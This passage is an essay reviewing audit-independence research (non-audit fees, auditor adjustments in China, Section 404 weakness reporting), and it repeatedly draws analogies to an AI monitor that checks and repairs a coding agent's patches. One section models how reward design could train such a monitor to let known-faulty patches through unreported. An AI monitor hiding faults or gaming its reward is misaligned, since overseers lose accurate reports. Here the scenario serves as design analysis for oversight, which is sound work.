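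Frankel and colleagues found that companies that paid their auditors high non-audit fees were more likely to meet analysts' earnings forecasts exactly or beat them by one cent a share, and less likely to fall just short. A typical company's chance of meeting or just beating the forecast was 8% higher if the non-audit share of its auditor's fees was in the highest quarter rather than the lowest. High non-audit fees also went with larger discretionary accruals, while high audit fees went with smaller ones.

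A third test found that companies with high non-audit fees were no more likely than others to report a slight rise in profit over the previous year, which managers also like to show. Nelson suggested that investors at the time cared mainly about forecasts. That is plausible, but such explanations are easy to find once the result is known.

Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, challenged these findings. They adjusted the accruals for each company's performance, because a company having a very good or very bad year tends to have unusual accruals whoever audits it. If such companies also buy more consulting, the consulting will look like the cause. According to Quick and colleagues' summary, after the adjustment high fees were still associated with larger accruals overall, but not with accruals that raised profit. This seriously weakens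 the original interpretation, because an auditor who gives in to management would usually be letting it overstate profit. Ashbaugh and colleagues also found no significant link between fees and meeting forecasts.

Chung and Kallapur (2003), in *Client importance, nonaudit services, and abnormal accruals*, questioned the use of the fee ratio. A small company that pays $10,000 for its audit and $90,000 for advice has a ratio of 0.9, but an audit firm with billions in revenue would lose little if that company left. DeAngelo's theory is about how much the auditor stands to lose, so Chung and Kallapur divided each client's fees by the audit firm's U.S. revenue or by the local office's estimated revenue. According to Quick and colleagues, the study found no link between these measures and accruals.

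Quick and colleagues report that DeFond and others found no link between non-audit fees and going-concern warnings in the United States in 2002, and that Geiger and Rama found none a year later. These results are also some evidence against the idea that consulting corrupts auditors, because the warning is the auditor's own decision. However, a 2001 study of bankrupt Australian companies found that auditors with higher non-audit fees gave fewer warnings.

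Top accounting journals rarely publish replications or null results, but they published several about this question. Habib quotes the accounting scholar Jere Francis, who suspected that the 2002 study had upset the profession and that some academics sympathized. His suspicion doesn't make the replies wrong. The adjustment for performance was reasonable, and the 2002 finding was not very secure if that adjustment made it disappear.

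### Adding up the results

Quick and colleagues reviewed 124 studies published in 44 journals between 1985 and 2022 and listed the result of each. The table below gives approximate totals by main result. Some studies appear in more than one row because they used several measures.

| Measure | Worse with more non-audit services | No clear difference | Better | Depends on the service, client or period |
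|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatements | 2 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Going-concern warnings | 4 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Qualified audit opinions | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Unusual accruals and other signs of managed profits | 7 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| Other measures of the accounts | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Reactions of investors and others | 15 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

The first five rows cover actual audit quality. Only about a fifth of those results show plain harm, and Quick and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence of it. By contrast, more than two-fifths of the studies of reactions show harm. Most British research links higher fees with worse audits, while studies from the United States, Australia and New Zealand mainly find no significant effect.

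A count like this gives the same weight to a tiny effect as to a large one. Habib's meta-analysis, which averages the results of 42 studies, found a correlation of 0.02 between the fee ratio and poor financial reporting, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That explains about 0.04% of the variation between companies. The correlation is statistically significant mostly because the combined sample is so large. When Habib used an auditor's total fees from a client instead of the ratio, the correlation fell to 0.009 and was no longer significant.

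The correlation was 0.04 for stock and bond market reactions, about 0.03 for audit opinions, and 0.01 for accruals, where the margin of error includes zero. For restatements it was −0.03, so companies with higher ratios had slightly fewer restatements, though Habib had few studies of restatements. Results varied across studies far more than chance would produce, and the type of measure explained only 14% of that variation. An average of 0.02 could therefore come from a small effect everywhere, or from harm in some places and benefits in others.

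Many studies of investors measure how far a share price moves when profits are higher or lower than expected. If investors distrust the accounts, the price should move less. Other researchers look at what companies pay to borrow, or at how many shareholders vote against reappointing the auditor. Quick and colleagues point out that a company that needs a lot of consulting may be in trouble, and investors may be reacting to that instead. But the results fit IESBA's separate concern with independence in appearance. A shop that hired one vendor to write and check its code might find that its customers trusted the checks less, even if the checks were just as good.

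### When consulting distracts the whole firm

Most of these studies test whether auditors go easy on clients that buy their consulting. Beardsley and others (2021) tested whether consulting distracts auditors from auditing, by comparing local offices of audit firms that focused more or less on non-audit work. According to Quick and colleagues, clients of the offices that focused more on non-audit work had more restatements and a higher risk of misstatement, as estimated by a formula that uses a company's accounts. Clients did not differ in accruals or in meeting forecasts, and a focus on tax work did no harm.

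A 2019 paper by Beardsley and others found more restatements at offices that both focused on consulting and faced pressure on their audit fees. In 2020, Donelson and others studied offices whose firms had acquired consulting businesses. Restatements became less common if the acquired business was related to auditing and more common if it wasn't. One would expect this pattern if some outside work makes auditors better at their jobs and other work only takes up their time.

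Banning an audit firm from consulting for its own audit clients wouldn't prevent this kind of harm, because the harm doesn't come from loyalty to a client and the firm could do just as much consulting for other companies. An AI vendor might have the same problem if it put its best engineers and most of its training budget into writing fixes, and its monitor became worse at noticing faults. Using one model to find faults and another to repair them wouldn't help, because the vendor would still have to divide its resources between them. The audit findings come from comparing offices, though, and an office that attracts a lot of consulting may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

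### Whether services closer to the accounts do more harm

If self-review were the main danger, services that come closer to producing the audited figures should do more harm.

Actuarial work for an insurance company is about as close as an auditor can come to repairing what it monitors. An insurer has to estimate how much it will pay on claims that are still open. This estimate, called the loss reserve, is one of the most important figures in its accounts. If the audit firm's actuaries help to calculate it, the audit team has to judge a number that its own colleagues produced. Gaver and Paterson studied this arrangement in 2014, and Quick and colleagues list their study as finding that it harmed the quality of the reserves.

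An auditor who designs a client's accounting system influences the figures less directly, since the system produces them but the auditor doesn't choose them. In *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that restated their accounts between 1995 and 2000 with similar companies that didn't. They found no significant link between restatements and fees for designing or installing financial information systems. If anything, later research links such services to better outcomes, with one study finding better accounts and another finding that investors valued the companies more highly.

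Internal auditors check a company's records and procedures on behalf of its own management. When an outside auditor also does this job, it may later rely on its own checks. Kinney and colleagues found no significant link between this arrangement and restatements either. In 2012, Prawitt and others found that companies that bought internal audit work from their outside auditors had a lower risk of misleading or fraudulent accounts.

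Tax advice is harder to classify because some of it affects the accounts directly and some hardly at all. Kinney and colleagues found fewer restatements among companies that paid their auditors more for tax services. A 2011 study by Seetharaman and others found the same for tax-related restatements but no difference for restatements in general, so the benefit seems to appear where the auditor's extra knowledge would be useful. Studies of the tax figures themselves have produced conflicting results. Gleason and Mills found in 2011 that companies buying tax advice from their auditors had better tax reserves, but two studies from 2021 and 2022 found that such companies had worse tax estimates.

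Kinney and colleagues found some association between restatements and services that companies didn't specify. Of the study's results, this one fits the self-review explanation least well, because many of these services were probably general consulting with no direct effect on the accounts. The association may come from the fees or from distraction, or the category may include work quite close to the accounts under a vague label. The study's significant results came mainly from the larger companies.

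So how close a service is to what the auditor checks doesn't predict harm very well. The closest service looks harmful, but that evidence comes from one study of one industry, and the next two look harmless or even useful. One likely reason is that closer work makes auditors less neutral but also teaches them more about the client. An auditor who has built a client's accounting system, for example, knows where it is likely to go wrong. A monitor that rewrites a database command does work more like the actuary's than the tax adviser's, so the general finding of no clear harm is not very reassuring.

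### What happened when regulators restricted the services

Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning about as much from other services to Enron as from the audit. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following year. Section 201 bans auditors from selling nine kinds of service to listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing accounting systems, internal audit and actuarial work. Tax advice is still legal if the company's audit committee approves it. Habib reports that the act's drafters relied on the study by Frankel and colleagues. He also quotes a 2005 review that found no evidence that non-audit fees had caused Andersen's failures at Enron.

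Several studies in the review by Quick and colleagues found harm before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and little or none after it. An Australian study found the same pattern before and after a reform there. This may mean the bans worked. But Andersen also collapsed in 2002, and the act created the PCAOB to inspect auditors, so American auditors had good reasons to be more careful whatever they were selling. In Taiwan, one study found harm in 2003 and none in 2004, after an accounting scandal.

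In 2005, the PCAOB tightened the rules on tax services, including by banning fees that depend on the result. Lennox studied the effect in 2016. Companies bought less tax advice from their auditors, but according to Quick and colleagues, misstatements did not become less common and going-concern warnings did not change. This is better evidence than most of the fee studies provide, because a regulator imposed the change and companies did not choose it themselves. It suggests that the tax services companies gave up had done little damage to audits, although misstatements are rare enough that Lennox could have missed a small improvement.

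The European Union went further with a 2014 regulation, which took effect in 2016 and bans auditors from selling certain services to the listed companies, banks and insurers they audit. It also limits fees for the permitted services to 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. The European Commission had proposed that the largest audit firms should sell no other services at all.

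The argument for capping consulting is that a little of it teaches the auditor something, while a lot creates dependence. Nobody had properly tested this when Quick and colleagues wrote their review, because the studies of the cap used data from before it took effect. Quick and colleagues consider the cap appropriate in principle but possibly too loose, and a complete ban unnecessarily strict. They think the evidence on actual audit quality doesn't justify restrictions, so the case for them rests on investors' confidence.

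Britain told its four largest audit firms to separate their audit and consulting businesses by June 2024, but let each firm keep both. This is a little like running an Inspector and a Mechanic as separate programs from the same vendor. Quick and colleagues found only surveys on whether this kind of separation within a firm reassures people, and the results were mixed.

A ban on selling other services could also make audits worse. *The Effects of Restricting Nonaudit Services on Audit Quality and Audit Value*, by Chan and Liu, presents a model in which an auditor can win consulting work only after giving a clean opinion, which tempts it to suppress bad news. But the auditor also learns things from a thorough audit that make its consulting more valuable, so the prospect of consulting gives it a reason to work harder on the audit. In the model, a strict enough ban restores the auditor's full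 independence but reduces its effort.

A ban on selling other services could lower audit quality. Suppose an auditor finds 80% of misstatements before the ban and reports 90% of those, or 72% of the total. After the ban, it reports everything it finds, but it makes less effort and finds only 70%. Chan and Liu show that the loss of effort outweighs the gain in honesty when the auditor's legal liability is small enough, but that the ban improves audits when liability is large. An AI monitor pays no damages, so whether banning it from making repairs would help depends on how heavily its developer penalizes it for faults it fails to report.

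### Why finding no effect proves little

These studies measure audit quality with proxies that are only loosely related to it, which makes any true effect look smaller. Suppose the true correlation is 0.10 between non-audit fees and bad audits, and 0.20 between bad audits and unusual accruals. If the remaining differences in accruals are unrelated to fees, the correlation between fees and accruals will be 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, which is Habib's average. Nobody knows the actual correlation between bad audits and unusual accruals, so the true effect may not be 0.10, but a measured correlation of 0.02 doesn't rule out an effect that large.

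Restatements are a better measure, but they are rare, so a study could easily miss a large increase in them. Suppose 2% of companies restate their accounts in a given year, and heavy consulting raises this by half, to 3%. In a study of 1,000 companies, half paying their auditors low consulting fees and half paying high ones, a researcher would expect 10 restatements in the first group and 15 in the second. Chance alone often produces a gap of five. With 4,000 companies, the expected numbers are 40 and 60. That difference only just reaches the usual standard for statistical significance, so the study would still miss the effect about half the time.

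Companies also choose which services to buy. A fast-growing company may need a lot of advice and also have messy accounts, which makes consulting look harmful. A well-run company may buy tax advice early and have good accounts anyway, which makes the advice look useful. Lisic found in 2014 that tax services were associated with less manipulation of tax expenses at companies with effective audit committees and more at companies with weak ones. The committee's quality might change how the services affect the accounts, but it might also influence which services the company buys.

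Even a perfect measure of audit quality would show only the net effect of consulting. If consulting makes an auditor 10% better at finding errors and 10% less willing to report them, the two effects nearly cancel out, and a study would find almost no change. Separating them would matter to an AI developer, because there may be ways to let a monitor learn from repair work without making it less willing to report problems.

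Some researchers have tried to separate what auditors learn from other services from the leniency those services might encourage, by looking at services that a company buys from its auditor later. An auditor can't learn from consulting it hasn't done yet, but the prospect of that work might make it more lenient. Causholli and others published a study of this kind in 2014. As Quick and colleagues summarize the study, American companies that later bought more services showed more signs of managed profits before Sarbanes-Oxley, but not afterward. There was no such link for restatements or going-concern warnings. The result for profits is some of the best evidence that expected fees can weaken an auditor's independence, and a study that finds no effect of current fees could easily miss this.

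Regulators banned the services that worried them most. In 2000, before the American fee data became available, the SEC prohibited auditors from doing the bookkeeping for listed clients. Most American studies from after 2002 compare companies that buy only permitted services, so they can't show what would happen if the banned services were allowed again. A study by Koh and others is a partial exception because it used fees that American companies had disclosed between 1978 and 1980. It found no harm to the accounts, and some benefit from information technology services.

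Consulting may look more harmful or more helpful than it is, because journals prefer significant results and researchers can try several fee measures and groups of clients until one of them gives an effect. This may explain many of the 46 results on actual quality that depend on the service, client or period. Quick and colleagues suspect that the true relationship is even weaker than the published studies suggest. The research as a whole makes it unlikely that services that regulators still allow cause great damage at most companies. It is much less informative about a service that produces the audited figures themselves.

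### The 2026 review of the American rules

The SEC is reviewing its rules on auditor independence. In May 2026 its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, argued that the PCAOB could revise or rescind the independence rules it adopted more than two decades ago, saying "They don't need their own rules" (Bloomberg Law, *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says*, 2026).

The strongest criticism comes from The Dig's *Auditor independence*, a newsletter article by a journalist who used to work at two of the largest accounting firms. She sees the review as more deregulation to benefit those firms, and notes that the PCAOB's chairman, the head of the board that sets American accounting standards, and Hohl are all retired partners of EY, one of those firms. She also suspects that tax services are a large part of the motive. The PCAOB's 2005 rules stop auditors from charging audit clients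 tax fees that depend on the result, and it is unclear whether that ban would survive if the PCAOB gave up its own rules.

*SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports that Hohl told a conference on June 4 that the SEC does not want weaker standards. He said the SEC needs to check whether its rules still work now that private equity firms are buying into accounting firms and both auditors and their clients are adopting AI. He also said that one company had told him the independence rules left it with no choice of auditor. This can happen when a multinational buys consulting from several of the few firms large enough to audit it.

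Hohl's denial is hard to reconcile with simply dropping the PCAOB's rules. The PCAOB's *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards (Amended)* requires firms to follow the stricter rule when the board's interim independence standards differ from the SEC's. Unless the SEC added the stricter provisions to its own rules, removing those standards could therefore relax some requirements but couldn't tighten any. Hohl would presumably reply that some of the PCAOB's rules are obsolete. Many of them date from the 1980s and 1990s, when the accounting profession wrote them for itself, and he says that some conflict with newer SEC rules.

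According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026), Hohl plans to update the SEC's informal guidance first, then work with the PCAOB on its standards, and then possibly revise the SEC's own rules. He doesn't expect the SEC to propose a new rule before 2027.

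## Studies that compare accounts before and after the auditor's corrections

Researchers need a company's draft accounts as well as its published ones to separate the company's bookkeeping from its auditor's corrections. In most countries the drafts stay in the auditor's files, but researchers have reconstructed them for thousands of companies in China.

### What the Chinese records contain

Since 2006, China's Ministry of Finance has required every audit firm to file a yearly report on its own work. According to Liu and Tong (2023), in *The Effect of Public Firm Audit Regulation on Private Firm Auditing*, these reports include the adjustments the firm made at each client, along with its fees and opinions. A researcher can reverse the adjustments to recover the draft figures. If a company published a profit of $8 million after the auditor's adjustments removed $2 million, the draft showed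 $10 million. Liu and Tong's sample covers 16,107 yearly audits of 3,440 listed companies between 2013 and 2018.

The online shop would have the same kind of information if it kept the agent's original patches next to the versions its monitor delivered. Neither record shows every error, because an error that the auditor or monitor missed is in both versions. Some errors in published accounts are found later, and companies restated about 3.2% of the accounts in Liu and Tong's sample.

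An adjustment happens only if the draft contains a misstatement and the auditor detects it and gets management to correct it. A company with no adjustments may therefore have had an accurate draft or a careless auditor. Xiao, Geng and Yuan, writing in the China Journal of Accounting Research (2020), add that management can refuse a correction. The auditor may then accept management's reasons and waive the adjustment, or give a modified opinion, which warns readers of a problem, instead of the usual clean one.

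Xiao and colleagues studied how many days auditors spent on each audit between 2006 and 2011. Auditors who spent more days were more likely to make adjustments, especially ones that lowered profit. They were no more likely to give modified opinions overall, but they were more likely to do so when they had made no adjustment. Repair and public warning therefore seem to be substitutes, probably because the auditor usually has nothing left to warn about once management accepts a correction. Auditors may also stay longer because they have found errors, though Xiao and colleagues got the same results when they tried to allow for this.

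American regulators have similar records from their inspections of audit firms. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper used these records in *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments* to examine how often management makes the corrections auditors propose and how often the two sides waive them. One worry behind the study is that auditors and clients waive errors because the amounts are small, even when the errors may matter for other reasons.

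Chen, Krishnan and colleagues (2020) show in *Do Big 4 Auditors Enhance Audit Quality?* that published accounts alone can be a misleading measure of audit quality. In China, clients of the Big 4, the world's largest accounting firms, published better accounts than other companies, with less earnings management and fewer restatements. But their drafts were also better, and after Chen and colleagues allowed for this, the difference in the published accounts was no longer significant. The Big 4 were also less likely to make adjustments that lowered profit. Ranking auditors by restatements would therefore have favored the Big 4, although ranking them by corrections might not have, and neither ranking would have measured how well they audit.

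The comparison may slightly understate what the Big 4 contribute. A company that expects a strict auditor may prepare its draft more carefully, in which case the auditor deserves some credit for the draft. Similarly, a coding agent trained alongside a strict monitor might write better patches, so judging the monitor only by its repairs could undervalue it.

### What auditors' corrections change

In *The effect of audit adjustments on earnings quality*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2016) compared Chinese companies' profits before and after adjustment. The adjusted profits were smoother (they varied less from year to year) and more persistent (one year's profit was a better guide to the next). Correcting the $2 million sale that a company counted a month too early would tend to have both effects, because the error inflates one year's profit at the expense of the next. The adjustments also improved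 the quality of accruals.

The study also found that adjustments lowered signed accruals more than absolute accruals, which ignore the minus sign. This affects how much weight to give the research on consulting fees. Suppose auditors remove $2 million of profit from each of two companies. The first company's accruals fall from $3 million to $1 million, and the second's fall from −$1 million to −$3 million. The average signed figure drops from $1 million to −$1 million, but the average absolute figure stays at $2 million, so a researcher who looked only at absolute accruals would see no effect from the auditors' work.

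The critics of the 2002 fee study found that high consulting fees were associated with larger accruals overall, but not with accruals that raised profit. If signed accruals are the better guide to what auditors do, the second result deserves more weight, and the evidence that consulting made auditors lenient looks even weaker.

Many more companies report a tiny profit than a tiny loss, and researchers often take this as a sign that managers pushed their figures above zero and auditors let them. If auditors were stopping this, their corrections should have moved some of these companies back into loss. Lennox and colleagues found that the bunching of companies just above zero was as strong after the audit as before.

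Lim, Suwardy and Zhang (2023), in *Audit adjustments and the discontinuity in earnings distribution around zero*, found the same in data that also included waived adjustments. They suggest that false accounting may not be the cause. For example, a company heading for a small loss can cut its advertising in December, and an auditor would have nothing to correct. Or auditors may miss small manipulations. Either way, a count of tiny profits is a poor measure of how well auditors do their job.

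These studies show that auditors change the accounts, but not whether auditors resist managers who badly want a particular figure. *Earnings management, audit adjustments, and the financing of corporate acquisitions* (Lennox, Wang and Wu, 2018) examines companies that have a reason to exaggerate their earnings because they are buying another company with their own shares. The higher the share price, the fewer shares the buyer has to issue. A $100 million purchase takes 10 million shares at $10 each, but only 8 million at $12.50. A company that pays cash has much less to gain from a high share price.

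Lennox, Wang and Wu compared how adjustments changed around the acquisition in the two groups, to cancel out anything that affected all buyers equally. Auditors made larger downward adjustments just before purchases that companies paid for with shares. Penalties from regulators suggested that these corrections were justified rather than overcautious. However, the auditors' modified opinions suggested that some irregularities remained in the published accounts.

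This is fairly good evidence that auditors who correct accounts can still act against management's wishes, and that they sometimes report what they couldn't get corrected. The study has no comparison group of auditors who could only report, so it can't show whether the power to correct made these auditors more or less willing to do either.

In 2014, Lennox, Wu and Zhang used the same kind of data to study what happens when a new partner, the senior accountant in charge, takes over an audit. China limits how long one partner can sign a listed company's accounts, normally to five years. The researchers found more adjustments in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. Because the time limit forced the change, the drafts probably didn't just happen to be worse in those two years.

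The new partner has no earlier judgments to defend, and a developer could imitate this by starting the monitor in a fresh context or replacing it with a different model. The departing partner may have been more careful because a colleague was about to take over the file. Imitating that effect might require the monitor to expect a review, which a developer could test by telling only some copies that another model will check their work. All these partners could propose corrections, though, so the study is about familiarity with a client rather than the power to repair.

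### A disclosure rule that reduced corrections

*Mandatory Internal Control Audits, Audit Adjustments, and Financial Reporting Quality* (Lennox and Wu, 2022) provides the main reason to doubt that a log would solve the problems of silent repair. It studies China's introduction of a rule requiring auditors to examine listed companies' internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors out of the accounts, and to disclose any weaknesses publicly. On average, the rule did not improve the accounts.

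Lennox and Wu argue that the rule caused more conflict between auditors and their clients. Before the rule, the finance director of the company that counted its $2 million sale too early could accept the auditor's correction, and investors would never hear about it. Under the rule, the same error may show that nobody checks shipping dates before recording sales, and the auditor may have to publish that. The director now has a reason to dispute the error or delay handing over the shipping records.

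According to Lennox and Wu, these conflicts made auditors less likely to detect and correct misstatements. Auditors may also have their own reasons to avoid disputes. Walton College's *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners* reports that audit partners in the United States who give unfavorable opinions on controls tend to end up with less attractive clients.

China applied the rule to some companies earlier than others. Lennox and Wu compared many companies already under the rule with those not yet under it, and found that adjustments fell significantly after the rule arrived. A recession or a nationwide change in auditing is an unlikely cause, because it would probably have affected both groups.

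Material misstatements in the published accounts increased among clients whose adjustments had fallen and decreased among the other clients, and the two changes canceled out. With invented numbers, misstatements might have risen from 40 to 58 in the first group and fallen from 60 to 42 in the second, leaving the total at 100. A regulator who looked only at the total would have concluded that the rule had no effect.

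DeAngelo's definition of audit quality covers both whether auditors discover problems and whether they report them. The rule seems to have made auditors at some companies discover fewer problems, although it was meant to make them report more of the ones they found.

### Other explanations for the fall

Misstatements increased where adjustments fell, which better company controls can't explain. At some companies, though, the rule may have worked, with improved controls leaving fewer errors in the drafts for auditors to correct.

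Deng and Wen (2024), in *The Role of Internal Control Disclosure in Financial Reporting Precision*, offer a theoretical model in which companies invest less in their controls when they must disclose information about them. This could explain the extra misstatements. But worse controls should also give auditors more errors to correct, so the model doesn't explain the fall in adjustments unless auditors also became worse at finding errors.

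Bucaro and Estep (2022) offer a psychological explanation called licensing, in which doing one good thing makes people feel freer to be lax about the next. In their first experiment, auditors who had reported a control weakness then accepted more aggressive accounting from the client than auditors who had reported none. In a second experiment, reminding auditors of the goal of audit quality reduced the effect.

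If licensing were the main cause, corrections should have fallen mostly at companies where the auditor reported a weakness, whereas if auditors were avoiding conflict with clients, corrections should also have fallen at companies where they reported none. Those auditors would have made fewer corrections to avoid having to report a weakness.

The design also has weaknesses. China started with companies that were also listed abroad rather than choosing at random, and these companies may have been changing in other ways. In *Changes in internal control disclosure and analyst forecasts around mandatory disclosure*, Ji, Lu and colleagues point out that many companies were already publishing reports on their controls voluntarily before China made such reports compulsory in 2012. The rule was less of a change for those companies.

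Other reforms affected auditors too. Deng, Hope and colleagues found in *Capital market liberalization and auditors' accounting adjustments* that auditors changed how they adjusted accounts after a program linked the Shanghai and Hong Kong stock exchanges. Comparing companies that began control audits early with those that began later removes this effect only if the program affected both groups equally.

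The comparison between the two groups of clients is less reliable than the finding that adjustments fell overall, because it sorts companies by something that happened after the rule began. Even if the rule had no effect and auditors missed some errors by chance, a company whose auditor missed an error would have fewer adjustments and more misstatements than one whose auditor caught it, which could produce part of the pattern. The rule therefore quite likely reduced corrections, but it is less certain how much damage this did or whether conflict with clients was the reason.

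Some disclosure requirements don't have this effect. A Chinese standard published in 2016 requires auditors of listed companies to describe the "key audit matters", the parts of the audit that needed the most attention, and to explain how they handled each one. Liu and Tong found fewer restatements after the standard took effect.

Liu and Tong's evidence is weaker than Lennox and Wu's in one respect, because companies also listed in Hong Kong came under the standard only a year before the rest, which leaves little time to compare the two groups. Liu and Tong also treat higher audit fees and fewer tiny profits as signs of better auditing. But higher fees may just pay for the extra paperwork, and the two studies of bunching around zero give reasons to doubt the measure based on tiny profits.

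Still, the two rules might plausibly work differently. Audit reports for all listed companies must include key audit matters, and the most common ones are routine subjects such as when to count revenue, so reading one doesn't tell an investor that the company did anything wrong. Reporting a control weakness, by contrast, faults the company, and an auditor's correction can expose the weakness.

### When a log could discourage repair

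The shop could make the same mistake if it attached an expensive report to every repair. In the earlier example, a monitor earned nothing for letting a faulty patch through, because the developer always knew whether the delivered patch was sound. Suppose the shop notices only 10% of the faulty patches that reach the website, and the developer gives the monitor 1 point for every patch that appears sound. The monitor would then earn an average of 0.9 points for each patch it lets through knowing it is faulty.

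If the monitor repairs the patch, the repair works 90% of the time. When it fails, there is still a 90% chance that nobody notices. Suppose every repair also triggers a report that costs the monitor k points. Repairing then pays:

0.9 + (0.1 × 0.9) − k = 0.99 − k

Repairing a fault scores better than letting it through only if k, the number of points deducted for reporting the repair, is less than 0.09. A log entry with a deduction of 0.01 meets this condition. If the report interrupts an engineer and the deduction is 0.2, training would push the monitor to leave the fault alone. The monitor would then never repair anything silently, but the shop's website would be less secure.

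The shop might not notice if the monitor learned to ignore faults, because the log would be just as empty if the monitor couldn't detect them or the agent had stopped making mistakes. Planting faults would rule out the last possibility, since a working monitor would report them.

Automatically saving both versions of every patch would mean that repairs create no extra paperwork. As with key audit matters, a record would not imply that something had gone wrong. But if engineers replace a monitor whenever its log shows many repairs, repairs still count against it.

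Lennox, Wu and Zhang caution in their 2016 study that their findings from China may not hold in other countries. Liu and Tong describe government oversight as an important source of auditors' incentives in China, where regulators can fine auditors or suspend them from some kinds of work. The figures on adjustments come from the audit firms' own filings, so a firm might have exaggerated its corrections to look diligent.

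A coding agent has no share price to protect and doesn't hide shipping records from its monitor, so Lennox and Wu's explanation carries over to AI only if reports have unwelcome consequences for some other reason, such as training or annoyed engineers.

The ministry's filings are a log of repairs that audit firms send to a regulator and investors don't see. Auditors have kept making corrections while filing them, so a private record evidently doesn't stop repair altogether. But the filings began in 2006 and there are no earlier figures, so nobody knows whether auditors made more corrections before they had to record them.

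## Whether auditors report faults they helped to fix or failed to catch

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires auditors of larger American listed companies to give an opinion on the companies' controls as well as their accounts. An auditor who finds a material weakness, a flaw serious enough to let a material misstatement through, must give an adverse opinion on the controls, even if the published figures are right. So an auditor who moves a $2 million sale to the correct year may give the accounts a clean opinion and still have to tell investors that the company's procedures failed.

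Companies that buy more services from their auditor tend to report fewer weaknesses in their controls. Either the auditor's advice led them to fix the weaknesses early, or the weaknesses remained and nobody reported them. Investors see a clean opinion on controls in both cases.

### Fewer reported weaknesses

Quick and colleagues list several American studies that link higher non-audit fees to fewer reported weaknesses. Zhang and others found this link in 2007. Li and others found it in 2017, but only before a change in the auditing standard. Shi and others found it in 2021 in a sample of companies whose audit committees shared members.

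The result from Li and others counts against the idea that companies fixed their flaws, because a new auditing standard shouldn't stop good advice from working. It fits better with the idea that auditors used the old standard's vagueness to be lenient with valuable clients. But adverse opinions also became much rarer after the standard changed in 2007, which makes any link with fees harder to detect.

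Hermanson and Ye, in *Why Do Some Accelerated Filers with SOX Section 404 Material Weaknesses* (2009), studied 451 companies that all received an adverse opinion in the first year of Section 404. Another part of the act already required managers to tell investors about material weaknesses during the year, but only 27% of the companies had given any warning. Early repair can't explain why the rest gave none, because these companies plainly hadn't fixed everything. Warnings were more common where the auditor was more independent and did more work. However, the warnings came from managers, and companies that went on to sell new shares were less likely to give one, which points to a motive for managers more than for auditors.

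*Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compares 56 companies that admitted weaknesses in their internal controls only in an amended report with 344 that admitted them in their first report for 2004. Non-audit work made up a larger share of the fees that the late-admitting companies had paid their auditors. These companies also had fewer weaknesses, so their auditors may have had less to notice.

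### Did the companies fix the flaws?

De Simone, Ege and Stomberg (*Internal Control Quality*, 2015) argue that companies buying tax services really did have better controls. In data from 2004 to 2012, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in tax services went with about 13% fewer material weaknesses. If 100 in 1,000 companies would normally report a material weakness, a 13% drop would reduce that to 87.

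They think this is because an audit firm that also does tax work learns about important transactions sooner. For example, a company planning to buy a foreign subsidiary may ask the firm for tax advice months before the audit begins. If nobody is checking the subsidiary's figures, the audit team can then point this out while there is still time to fix it.

If this is right, tax services should help most when the audit team has the most to learn. De Simone and colleagues found that the effect was stronger after large changes in a company's operations that required new controls, and early in the relationship with the audit firm, when the audit team and the client had fewer established ways of communicating.

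Neither test rules out concealment. A company that has just reorganized has more flaws to hide as well as more to fix. In DeAngelo's model, an auditor early in a relationship has not yet earned back the cost of the first audit, so it would also be most anxious to please the client then. De Simone and colleagues conclude from their evidence as a whole that impaired independence isn't the cause. They are supported by the earlier finding that companies buying tax services had fewer restatements, since one would expect more errors to come out later if auditors had been hiding weaknesses.

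Shi and others found the opposite combination. Companies with high non-audit fees reported fewer weaknesses but had more restatements. Early repair can't easily explain this result, but concealment could, and so could an auditor too distracted to notice the weaknesses.

Chong, Laitinen and Myllymäki (2014), in *Incumbent audit firm-provided tax services*, challenge the favorable reading of tax services more directly. They studied only American companies that had misstated their accounts, reasoning that a misstatement is a sign of weak controls. Among these, companies that paid their auditors higher tax fees were less likely to disclose a weakness. Chong and colleagues infer that underlying problems went unacknowledged.

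Both studies' numbers could be right even if no auditor kept quiet about a weakness. Suppose 100 companies have an obvious weakness and 100 have a subtle one, and auditors report 60 of the obvious ones and 10 of the subtle ones, or 35% in all. Now suppose tax advice leads 80 companies in the first group to fix their weakness. Auditors who are as good and as honest as before will report 12 of the 20 remaining obvious weaknesses and 10 of the 100 subtle ones, or 18% in all. If a study looks only at companies that still have a weakness, successful advice makes the auditors seem more secretive. The same would happen to a monitor if the online shop judged it only by the faults that reached the website.

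Tax knowledge can also go with more reports. In *Auditor-Employed Tax Experts and Audit Quality*, Zimmerman, Minutti-Meza and colleagues studied tax experts who help the audit team rather than sell advice to the client. These experts account for about 5% of audit hours on average. Greater involvement went with more tax-related weaknesses and more restatements, which the researchers take as a sign that experts help auditors detect problems. But auditors also bring in more experts when a company's taxes are complicated, and complicated taxes produce more errors whoever checks them.

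### How many weaknesses go unreported

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had acknowledged the weakness while the accounts were wrong, and that share fell over time. Companies that needed outside capital were less likely to acknowledge a weakness. Nobody had fixed these faults in time, so when a weakness went unacknowledged, people must have missed it or chosen not to report it.

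Companies may have good reason not to report weaknesses in their internal controls. *Study disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire* (Global Compliance News, 2015) reports that Rice, Weber and Wu examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134 had reported weaknesses beforehand. According to the American Accounting Association, penalties were more likely for these companies than for the other 525, which had given investors no warning. The researchers suggest that a manager who has disclosed a weakness can't easily claim later not to have known about it.

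This is evidence that there was a motive to stay silent, but not that anyone acted on it. Companies that reported weaknesses may also have had worse problems, which would have led to penalties anyway.

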